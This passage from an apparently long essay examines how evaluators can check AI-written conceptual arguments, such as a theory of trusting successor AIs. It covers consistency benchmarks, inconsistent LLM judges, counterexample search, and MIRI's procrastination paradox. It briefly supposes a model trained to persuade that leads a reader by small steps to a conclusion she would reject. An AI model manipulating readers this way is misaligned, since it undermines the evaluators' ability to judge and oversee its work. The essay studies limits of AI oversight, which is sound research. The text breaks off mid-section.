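For 0.5 and 0.6 this is about 0.01, which they chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057 (own arithmetic), although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. An error of that size matters more near certainty, where it can turn a rare event into an almost impossible one. By the same method, the answers of 0.30 and 0.40 about the successor theory give about 0.011 and just fail.

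The study used ten constraints to test forecasters built on eight language models, on events whose outcomes were already known. The table shows how strongly a forecaster's average violation correlated with its Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
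| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten constraints | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general academic test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Paleka and colleagues included the last row as a comparison because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. All ten constraints together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the academic test did, so much of the correlation may just reflect general ability. The conditional probability check predicted accuracy considerably better, but it was the best of ten tested on a small number of forecasters.

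These correlations compare forecasters with one another. They don't show which of a single forecaster's answers are right. Knowing that would be more useful to an evaluator deciding whether to accept or reject one theory.

ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies these checks to questions that nobody can settle. Cooper and colleagues ask separate instances of a model for probabilities or rankings on conceptual issues, then test whether the answers are consistent with one another. Language models generated close to 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 (about 4 per cent) by hand, and only those count towards the index.

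A score of 100 would mean perfect consistency. In August 2026 even the highest-scoring models were still well below that, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach it. Some of these models correctly answer nearly every question about a fully described decision problem, so working out what follows from a stated case seems easier for them than keeping their own opinions consistent.

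Models that serve as judges are inconsistent too. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, showing the rule first alone and then in a longer list. One reply encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violation when it was shown all of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include that one. In almost all the inconsistent cases, the judge found a violation when shown the rule alone but not when shown the list, and inconsistencies became more frequent as the list grew.

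An evaluator might give a model a list of 20 possible faults and ask whether the successor theory has any of them. These results suggest that the model would miss faults it would report if asked about each one separately, so the evaluator would be more likely to wrongly accept the theory. The evaluator could ask about the faults both together and separately, then investigate every difference. The separate verdicts aren't necessarily right, since a model asked about only one fault may be biased toward reporting it.

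### What an inconsistency is evidence of

Cooper and colleagues say that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, we can't by default trust its reasoning on that set. They also say that if a model is very inconsistent on conceptual issues generally, its conceptual reasoning is lacking. Both conclusions are about the model, and a particular argument it wrote may still be sound.

An inconsistency inside the argument is much more serious than one between the argument and the model's other opinions. If two premises of the successor theory can't both be true, the argument is unsound, whatever anyone thinks of the model that wrote it. The evaluator doesn't have to decide which premise is false, although repairing the theory would require that. So an evaluator should check the commitments in the text first.

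A language model may not have opinions in the required sense. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), incoherent reports can mean either that the model's underlying beliefs break the laws of probability or that the method of asking failed to convey those beliefs faithfully. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) goes further and says that a language model has no single probability for an answer. In The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic researcher Josh Batson compares asking what a model really thinks to asking which of two contradictory pages expresses what a book really thinks. His team found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement is true.

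If he is right, there may be no single belief behind two contradictory answers, so the contradiction may not reveal a confused one. It still matters to an evaluator who planned to rely on one of the answers, because wording the question differently would have produced a different answer.

The constraint can also be faulty. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some may have described slightly different events. The risk is greater with conceptual questions. A philosopher might defend different answers to "Can the builder trust its successor?" and "Is the builder justified in relying on its successor?", even though they look like two wordings of one question. The evaluator must decide that the two questions are the same before she can treat a difference in the answers as an error, and the check can't help her do so.

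### Consistent and wrong

De Finetti's theorem requires only that some probability measure fits the answers. Such a measure exists for any theory that doesn't contradict itself, even a false one. A model that is certain of the successor theory, and equally certain of everything that follows from it, will pass every consistency check on its probabilities even if the theory is false.

A model can also pass consistency checks with uninformative forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent passes some of their checks, including negation and paraphrase. By their definitions, this forecaster satisfies seven of the ten constraints (own calculation). It would fail the conditional probability check, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a forecaster could satisfy all ten by treating every basic statement as a separate toss of a fair coin, giving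 0.5 to A, 0.25 to "A and B" and 0.75 to "A or B".

Experiments support the theory that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and then adjusts the answers to make them consistent. For example, forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation would become about 0.45 and 0.55 (my calculation). The system's forecasts became more consistent on the constraints used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and they did not reliably become more accurate.

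Fluri and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. According to Paleka and colleagues, an earlier study by Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. This fits Cohen and colleagues' cross-examinations, where a model's mistakes about the octahedron were consistent with each other.

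These experiments used older models and mostly relied on prompts or on adjusting answers afterward. Developers can now train for consistency directly. Liao and colleagues found that further training and clearer rules reliably made judges more consistent, but instructions to reason in a structured way did not. However, a measure of consistency alone doesn't distinguish a judge that is equally strict in both settings from one that is equally lenient in both.

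Having a model check its own reasoning has the same weakness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) warns that when a model doesn't notice that its reasoning fails to support its conclusion, an automated review can systematically approve flawed explanations. The reviewer's agreement is then not evidence that the explanation is sound.

Once developers reward consistency, a high score is weaker evidence of good reasoning. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversarial model generate checks that it predicts the forecaster will fail. An evaluator could also keep some types of constraint out of training and test only on those. Both methods would make the checks harder to pass without a coherent view of the subject, but that view could still be false.

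### Following an argument to its consequences

A consequence check compares a theory with something outside it. The evaluator, or a model she uses, works out what the theory implies in a case she can judge, and she decides whether that implication is acceptable.

If a theory implies a consequence, nobody can consistently think the theory more likely than the consequence. Suppose the evaluator is 80 per cent convinced of the successor theory, then learns that it implies something she considers only 10 per cent likely. She has to lower the first figure, raise the second, or do both. The laws of probability require a change but don't determine which one.

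The choice between rejecting a premise and accepting a surprising conclusion is easy when the conclusion is a contradiction, because no one could accept a contradiction as a discovery. Gottlob Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic from logic, and one of his axioms implied, roughly, that every condition picks out a set. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Frege didn't need intuitions about sets to see at once that his system was in serious trouble, and he added an appendix on the problem to the volume then in press.

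An observable consequence is nearly as useful, and it can support a theory. When Augustin Fresnel submitted his wave theory of light for a French prize in 1818, Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the centre of the shadow of a round disc. He thought this absurd and offered it as an objection. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. If the committee had judged by what seemed absurd, it would have rejected a theory that was right on this point.

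For most conceptual arguments, there is no experiment like Arago's to show whether an unwelcome consequence is true. Derek Parfit described the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to total utilitarianism, one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. It follows that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which far more people have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

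Giving up total utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty. Consider three worlds, where a life with a welfare of 0 is on the border of being worth living.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion |
| Second | The same 1 billion at 101, and 99 billion more at 1 | 200 billion |
| Third | The same 100 billion people as in the second, all at 3 | 300 billion |

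The second world seems better than the first, because everyone in the first is better off in the second and the extra people have lives worth living. The third seems better than the second, because the same people have more total welfare, shared equally. If "better than" is transitive, the third world is better than the first, even though everyone in the third has a life only slightly better than none. The argument uses only these two comparisons and transitivity, without a premise about adding up welfare across all populations.

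The two comparisons, transitivity, and the denial of the repugnant conclusion can't all be true, just as the answers of 0.30 and 0.40 can't both be. Able philosophers have disagreed for decades about which is false. Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the repugnant conclusion and argues that lives barely worth living may be much like our own. Some theorists reject the step from the first world to the second because they hold that adding a person makes the world better only if that person's life is not just worth living but above some higher level. Larry Temkin has questioned transitivity. Parfit spent years looking for a theory that would avoid the conclusion without having other consequences just as bad.

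If we judge populations by average rather than total welfare, the repugnant conclusion no longer follows. But if everyone alive were in agony, at a level of −100, adding people at −90 would raise the average, so the theory implies that creating people who suffer terribly would be an improvement. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every condition on a short list, though each looks very hard to deny. An evaluator who rejected every theory with an unwelcome consequence would therefore have to reject all of them, including the correct one if there is one.

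In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists with differing views agreed that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. This is some evidence that experts can agree on how much a consequence counts against a theory even when they don't agree on which theory is right. However, people who thought the repugnant conclusion was enough to reject a theory presumably didn't sign.

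### Weighing the theory against the case

The usual method for making these choices is reflective equilibrium, a term that John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect judgements about particular cases, leaving out those made in haste or under the influence of self-interest.
2. Look for general principles that would explain them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever has less support.
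4. Repeat until the principles and judgements fit together, including with whatever else one believes about the subject.

Any judgement or principle can be revised. For total utilitarianism, one would ask how confident people are that the first world is better than the third, and whether something could explain that confidence even if it were mistaken. Some defenders of the repugnant conclusion argue that our reaction to cases like this is unreliable because nobody can really imagine billions of lives. One would also ask how good the arguments for the theory are and whether its rivals do any better.

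Two people can follow every step carefully and end up with opposite views, because they began with different judgements or weighed them differently. Richard Brandt objected that if the initial judgements have no credibility, making them fit together doesn't give them any. This objection applies to people just as it does to a consistent model.

The successor theory could have consequences of each kind. Suppose two successors meet its condition but reach opposite answers to the same question. If the theory permits the builder to believe whatever such a successor concludes, it permits the builder to believe a contradiction, and the author must change it. The theory might also imply that a successor will make no more errors than its builder on questions that people can check. Engineers can measure that, and a clear failure would refute the claim, though success would not establish that the successor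 is trustworthy on questions people cannot check.

Suppose the theory implies that the builder should side with its successor against every human specialist in the field. Some readers will take this as proof that the condition is too weak. Others will say that a successor built to know more than people should be expected to disagree with them, and that the theory only makes this explicit. Consequence checks like this mostly show the evaluator what accepting the theory would commit her to. The objection would also earn little credit under Cooper and colleagues' rating rubric if the implication was already "priced in".

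Even a derived contradiction needs checking, because derivations usually depend on extra assumptions. The successor theory's author could reply that accepting a conclusion means acting on it rather than believing it, so no contradiction follows. The evaluator would then have to judge whether the theory was meant this way from the start, and cross-examination might help.

Language models are well suited to deriving a theory's consequences. They can derive many more than a person would have time for, and where the theory is formal, a proof checker can verify the derivations. Judging whether the consequences are acceptable is harder to delegate. A model trained to be persuasive could lead a reader through small, agreeable steps to a conclusion she would have rejected at the start, and she might not be able to tell whether she had learned something or been worn down. She can partly protect herself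 by writing down her verdicts on a varied set of cases before reading the theory, preferably cases its author did not choose. She may still revise some verdicts afterwards, but she will know which ones she changed and can ask what reason she had.

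## Asking for counterexamples

Some implications of a theory are merely unwelcome, but others are plainly false, and one of those is enough to refute it. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power of a whole number is the sum of fewer than five others. For almost two centuries nobody could prove this or find an exception. Then in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for one, and it found

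27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. If somebody had written a 300-page argument for Euler's conjecture, a reader who knew this equation could reject the conclusion without reading the argument. She would know that the argument contained a mistake, though not where.

Asking for counterexamples helps with obfuscated arguments, where an honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. The debater can rebut the argument with a counterexample instead, but finding one can be very hard.

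*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) writes a general claim as H(x) ⟹ P(x), meaning that anything that meets conditions H also has property P. A counterexample is a case x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false, so checking one takes two judgements. For the successor theory, the evaluator would have to establish that a proposed design meets the theory's condition and that it doesn't deserve trust. The first judgement may be purely technical. The second is conceptual, but one described design is much easier to think about than all possible designs.

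### Which claims a single case can refute

A definition should cover every instance of a term and nothing else, so a single counterexample can refute it by showing that it includes too much or leaves something out. A single case is much less likely to refute other claims.

| Claim about successors | Effect of one genuine contrary case |
|---|---|
| Every design that meets the condition deserves trust | Refutes it |
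| A design deserves trust if and only if it meets the condition | Refutes it, in either direction |
| Designs that meet the condition usually deserve trust | Very little |
| Some possible design deserves trust | None |
| This is the best theory of trust, all things considered | Adds one consideration against it |

Many important conclusions in ethics and decision theory resemble the last row. Someone who thinks utilitarianism is the best moral theory on balance already expects it to have awkward cases, and believes its rivals have worse ones. Another awkward case may lower her confidence, but she can keep her view without contradiction.

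Counterexamples can test the deductive steps in an argument even when nobody can check its conclusion. A step is invalid if another argument of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. For example, someone might argue that a trustworthy successor AI would pass certain tests, this successor passes them, and so it is trustworthy. That argument has the same form as "If Socrates was a horse, he was mortal; he was mortal; so he was a horse." We can see that this step is invalid without a theory of trust, although the successor may still be trustworthy.

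An author can protect a claim from counterexamples by weakening it. For example, "Any system meeting the condition may trust its successor" can become "the condition generally supports trust", a change that is easy to miss. An evaluator should therefore ask the author to state the general claim exactly, and to say what kind of case would refute it, before anyone looks for one.

### Gettier's ten coins

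Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) is the most famous success of this method in philosophy. Gettier attacked the view that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it.

In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge, because it is true only by luck.

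Gettier first stated his two assumptions: that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that anyone who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion too. A defender of the definition could reject either assumption, but most philosophers found it easier to give up the definition.

Philosophers haven't agreed on a replacement definition of knowledge. One early proposal added that the reasoning must not pass through a false belief, such as Smith's belief that Jones will get the job. Alvin Goldman, who later described the novice's problem with two experts, published a well-known difficulty for this proposal in 1976. Henry is driving through an area full of fake barns that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one and thinks, "That's a barn." He hasn't reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers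 deny that he knows it's a barn, while others think he does. People agreed less about the cases as the repairs went further.

Gettier's method depends on readers sharing his verdict on Smith. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested a similar case on American students in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that thieves recently stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About a quarter of students from Western backgrounds said that Bob really knows Jill drives an American car, compared with more than half of students from East Asian and South Asian backgrounds.

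If that difference were real, the refutation might work only for readers from one culture. But the Asian groups were small, and several later studies failed to reproduce the result. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested such cases at 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages. In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), they report that people in very different places tend to say the person in the case lacks knowledge, though this tendency is stronger in some places than in others.

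So the verdict on Smith is shared outside English-speaking philosophy departments, which is better support than most philosophical counterexamples have. Gathering that support took about 15 years of surveys, even though the case needs no technical knowledge. An evaluator couldn't run the same survey on a case about formal systems and their successors, because few respondents would understand the question.

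### Excluding the awkward case

An author who faces a counterexample can also change what the words mean. Imre Lakatos described this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in the 1960s, in which a teacher and pupils discuss another claim of Euler's. For any polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces, the claim is that

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil then proposes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hole inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

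Another pupil replies that this "monster" isn't a polyhedron. He says a polyhedron is a surface, and the hollow cube has two separate surfaces, so it is two polyhedra. When the class finds more exceptions, he changes the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It can protect any claim indefinitely, and each new definition can sound reasonable.

Lakatos contrasted it with a better response, finding the step in the proof that the exception breaks. In the proof the class discusses, one removes a face of the polyhedron and stretches the rest flat, like a sheet of rubber. The hollow cube can't be flattened this way, so the revised theorem covers only polyhedra that can. This restriction comes from the proof and explains why the formula fails for the hollow cube.

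The successor theory's author might answer a counterexample by saying that the design isn't really a "successor", or that it doesn't meet the condition "in the relevant sense". An evaluator can ask which step of the argument needs this narrower reading. If the author can't name one, the author probably adopted it only to avoid the counterexample. The evaluator should also check that the narrower claim still covers the designs that people wanted to build. The evaluator can also ask isolated copies of the author whether the design meets the condition before telling them that it is a counterexample.

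### Trusting a successor by proof

Starting in 2012, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked on a real version of the successor problem. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a pattern of tiles.

In the simplest design, an agent takes an action only after it has proved that the action is safe. It uses some formal system T, a set of axioms and rules at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. One would expect it to reason like this:

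1. My successor will do only what it has proved in T to be safe.
2. Whatever someone can prove in T is true.
3. So whatever my successor does will be safe.

The agent can't justify the second line. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if such a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", then it can prove S. To guarantee in advance that everything it proves is true, the system would have to prove that conditional for every statement, including 0 = 1. It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

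This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, stops the agent from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even when the change looks obviously safe to a person. The agent can approve a successor with a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But if every generation has to be weaker than the last, a line of agents built in the ordinary way eventually runs out of usable systems.

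Marcello Herreshoff got around this by constructing an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves that everything provable in the next one is true. Every agent in an infinite line can then trust its successor. He also proved that all these systems are consistent, so no consistency check could have found a contradiction in any of them.

### The button that nobody presses

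The systems nevertheless prove things that are false. Fallenstein (2013), in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, explains why with a story about a button.

Imagine an infinite sequence of agents, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, one for each moment in time, where agent Aₙ reasons in system Tₙ. They all want somebody to press a button, and none of them cares when. Each agent looks for a proof that a later agent will press the button. If it finds one, it does nothing. Otherwise, it presses the button itself.

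Agent Aₙ now reasons as follows:

1. Either the next agent presses the button or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, its rule implies that it has found a proof, in Tₙ₊₁, that a later agent will press the button.
3. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
4. So a later agent will press the button in either case.

Aₙ has found its proof, so it doesn't press the button. Every other agent finds the same proof and does the same. No one ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that someone will.

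The third line uses exactly the kind of trust the sequence was built to allow. No other line is doubtful, and anyone who can follow the four lines can see that the outcome is wrong. Few readers could have found the fault by studying Herreshoff's construction and his consistency proof.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the formal version, a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in such a sequence proves the next one sound (incapable of proving anything false), then all of them have only "nonstandard models", meaning they can be true only of a number system with extra elements larger than every ordinary whole number. In that system someone does press the button, but at a time after 1, 2, 3 and every other moment an agent could reach.

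The man who built the sequence therefore helped to refute it. Yudkowsky also credits Jacob Hilton, and notes that the group had done most of the work at earlier workshops. MIRI held its first workshop on the subject in November 2012, and the write-up appeared in December 2013, so specialists who were actively looking for faults in their own proposals probably took about a year or less to find this one.

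A commenter on Fallenstein's post found a small gap even in the refutation. The proof assumes that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories, but Yudkowsky hadn't stated this assumption in his note. Fallenstein agreed. The gap doesn't affect the conclusion about AI, since an agent could only use a sequence that it can compute.

### What the button defeated, and what survived

The theorem rules out every sequence of this kind, however someone constructs it. It also gave researchers a standard test for other proposals.

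Paul Christiano had suggested that a system might assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. MIRI's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), describes how he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed this idea at the November 2012 workshop and showed that it avoided many classical paradoxes of self-reference. It adds that the Löbian obstacle remained, and that someone would first have to work out how a self-modifying agent would use the theory. Fallenstein did something close to this with the button example, in which all the agents could be certain that someone would press the button while none of them did. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced her report, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", in May 2014. A later proposal, reflective oracles, has the same problem. Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs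 that can themselves consult the device.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a formal model in which simple approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or stop it from justifying obviously safe changes to itself.

One repair, Fallenstein's version of the sequence, weakens the trust by having each system prove only that the next one is consistent. All of the systems are sound. An agent can then trust some of its successor's proofs, those of statements of the form "for every x, φ(x)", where a computer can check φ for each x.

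If a statement of this form is false, some number is a counterexample, and the successor's system can confirm the counterexample by calculation. If the system also proved the statement, it would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, every statement of this form that it proves must be true. "Someone will press the button" has the opposite form. If it is false, no single moment can show that, because someone might still press the button later.

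Lakatos recommended this kind of restriction, which comes from the proof and leaves something useful. Fallenstein points out that it still covers a goal such as "the world is not destroyed before time n". Goals about something that must eventually happen need further machinery. The first attempt at this was ungainly, and Nate Soares wrote it up as "Fallenstein's Monster".

A defender of the original sequence could reply that infinite lines of agents don't exist, so no real agent will face the problem. A last agent would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. The defender could also require that events in the far future matter very little, which removes the reward for waiting. Whether these replies are fair depends on what the theory was for. The sequence was valuable because it never ended, so its defenders can hardly save it by arguing that endless sequences are impossible.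 The theories also still prove a false statement, whatever one thinks about infinite decisions.

Another counterexample from the same workshop had a less decisive result. Abram Demski had proposed a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. If we learn that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have some property, the probability that an arbitrary number in that range has it should be about 0.9. The workshop's calculation gave about 0.5 under Demski's proposal.

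In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Demski wasn't convinced, because he expected the 90 per cent figure to rule out many theories and push the probability up. Another reader thought that the workshop's write-up had calculated a conditional probability wrongly. The write-up's author said this was possible, since he had written it in a hurry, but he offered a smaller example to illustrate the worry. They still had to argue about what the proposal implied, even though it was mathematically precise, whereas nobody disputed that the agents in the button case would fail to press it.

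The counterexamples ruled out bad theories of self-trust but didn't produce a good one. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Whether models can find counterexamples

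The people who found the button knew the subject extremely well. An evaluator would like a language model to search instead, since it can try far more cases.

Sinha and colleagues built a benchmark called REFUTE to test this on computer programs. They collected 324 incorrect programs submitted to programming contests in 2024 and early 2025. A model had to find an input for which the program gave the wrong output. A script then checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules and compared the program's output with a correct solution's. The researchers removed programs that random inputs could break, as well as a few in which contestants had hidden a fault to trick others. The contest site doesn't publish the inputs that broke the harder cases, so models couldn't have memorised them.

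OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, found a counterexample for 8.6 per cent of the programs, or 8.9 per cent when it saw worked examples first. Its contest rating suggests that it could solve about 48 per cent of the same problems, though the researchers didn't test this. Showing the model a correct solution raised its success rate at finding counterexamples only to 9.3 per cent.

Models did better when they could check their counterexamples against a correct solution. Sinha and colleagues asked models to write a program that generates random inputs, guided by what they thought was wrong, and a slow but simple solution for comparison. The models' own solutions were often wrong, so about 35 per cent of the attempts ended with a false counterexample. When DeepSeek-V3 could run a correct solution instead, its success rate rose from 4.0 to 15.1 per cent, the highest in the study.

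These models are long out of date, and current ones program much better. In debates that Elasky and colleagues ran in 2026, critics could find a specific input that broke a program. REFUTE still shows the value of a checker, because the weaker model did best once it could test its guesses against a correct answer.

Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a proof can establish that a counterexample is genuine. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (2025) introduced CounterMath, a set of 1,216 university-level proofs by counterexample. A simple proof of this kind uses the absolute value of x, which has no slope at 0, to refute the claim that every continuous function has a slope at every point. Models at the time struggled with CounterMath, especially in topology and real analysis. Further training on only 1,025 examples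 improved one model considerably, so the weakness may have come partly from too little training on such proofs.

### Models at the Counterexample Game

A newer study, *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), tests counterexamples in philosophy, which has no checker. It started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "weed", "to lie" and "to forgive". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a definition, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

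Five people (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) rated 60 of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples. On average, they rated 32 per cent as valid. Opus rated 60 per cent of the same counterexamples as valid.

Some of the counterexamples were good. One definition of "game" was "an activity done for fun". The model described a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, and all five people agreed that poker is still a game. Against a later definition, the model proposed children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected this counterexample because they didn't think make-believe of that kind was a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists.

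A model that accepts too many counterexamples will reject too many theories. But comparing the counterexamples Opus accepted with those it rejected shows that its verdicts had some value.

| Verdict by Opus | Human ratings of those counterexamples | Share that called them valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 180 | 47% |
| Invalid | 120 | 10% |

I calculated these figures from the published totals. An evaluator could let a model discard the counterexamples it considers invalid and lose few that people would have accepted. She would still have to judge the rest herself, and about half of them would be bad.

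The human raters, all philosophers from one department, often disagreed with each other too. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 57 to 78 per cent of the time. One definition of "to accuse" was to say that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought that the mother's remark was an accusation and that the definition covered it. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, or saying that the thing they did is wrong. This kind of disagreement doesn't arise with a program's output, which is either right or wrong.

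Repeated rounds didn't improve the definitions much. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three developers, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The researchers had told the models not to just list exceptions, but the definitions increasingly became lists of special cases. Each exception removes one awkward case without explaining it, as the pupil did by barring monsters. Letting the models see all the earlier rounds made no clear difference.

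The counterexamples also got worse. Opus, a lenient judge, rated 48 per cent of them valid at the start of these chains and 9 per cent at the end. A model asked for a counterexample will usually supply one whether or not a good one exists. A bad one may look as convincing as the fluent but worthless critiques that Cooper and colleagues' judge overrated before it was trained. If the author repairs the theory to meet a bad counterexample, the theory may become longer and worse.

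### What a failed search is worth

Suppose that a careful search for counterexamples to the successor theory finds nothing. If p is the chance that the theory was flawed before the search, and d is the chance that the search would find a flaw if there is one, the chance that it is flawed afterwards is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If an argument is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and a search finds 60 per cent of flaws, the chance that the argument is flawed when the search finds nothing is 0.5 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.3), or about 29 per cent. The table gives other values. I calculated all of these figures, assuming that the search never reports a flaw that isn't there.

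| Share of flaws the search finds | Chance of a flaw afterwards, if 50% before | Chance of a flaw afterwards, if 80% before |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 48% | 78% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |

The success rate in the first row is roughly that of the best model in the basic REFUTE tests. If a model that weak finds no counterexample, that is almost no evidence that a theory is sound. If most new theories of self-trust are flawed, as the history suggests, there is still a substantial risk that a theory is flawed even after it passes a search that finds 90 per cent of flaws.

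The evaluator doesn't know the search's success rate, so she doesn't know which row applies. Sinha and colleagues could measure the rate because they knew that every program in their set was wrong. Measuring it for theories of justified trust would require a set of theories known to be flawed, with flaws as hard to find as those still undiscovered. The known examples are unsuitable for testing a language model, because its training data includes Gettier's cases and may include the button example. If the evaluator knows only that the search finds between 20 and 90 per cent of flaws, and she starts from even odds that the theory is flawed, then after a search that finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is between 9 and 44 per cent.

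People can overlook a counterexample even when it is in print. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The man's belief is true, and he has the usual reasons for it, but he doesn't know the time. Russell used the case to show that true belief isn't enough for knowledge. It works just as well against the view that justified true belief is enough, but Gettier's paper against that view appeared 15 years later.

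The value of a failed search for counterexamples also depends on which kinds of case it covered. Someone could have tested Herreshoff's sequence on millions of lines of agents and found nothing wrong, if every line had a last agent to press the button. An evaluator should therefore ask which kinds of case the search left out and whether the theory is supposed to hold for any of them.

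## How often expert readers catch flaws in AI-written research

Nobody knows what share of the flaws in a theory of justified trust a specialist would find, but medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts.

In an early study described in *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none.

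A later trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, or about 29 to 33 per cent. Training some of the reviewers made little difference.

The error the reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with less than 40 per cent of those who didn't reject one.

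Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, but even three who each independently found 29 per cent of the errors would together miss about 36 per cent (own arithmetic).

Specialists who spent a month on the successor theory would have more time than most journal reviewers. But medical reviewers already know what a badly designed trial looks like, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a theory of trust can go wrong.

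### Flawed reasoning in AI-written answers

The BMJ's reviewers read work by people. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long answers and arguments, mostly written by language models, and had experts record what was wrong with the flawed ones. They then tested whether other readers could name the error. The table shows the share of flawed items whose error these readers named.

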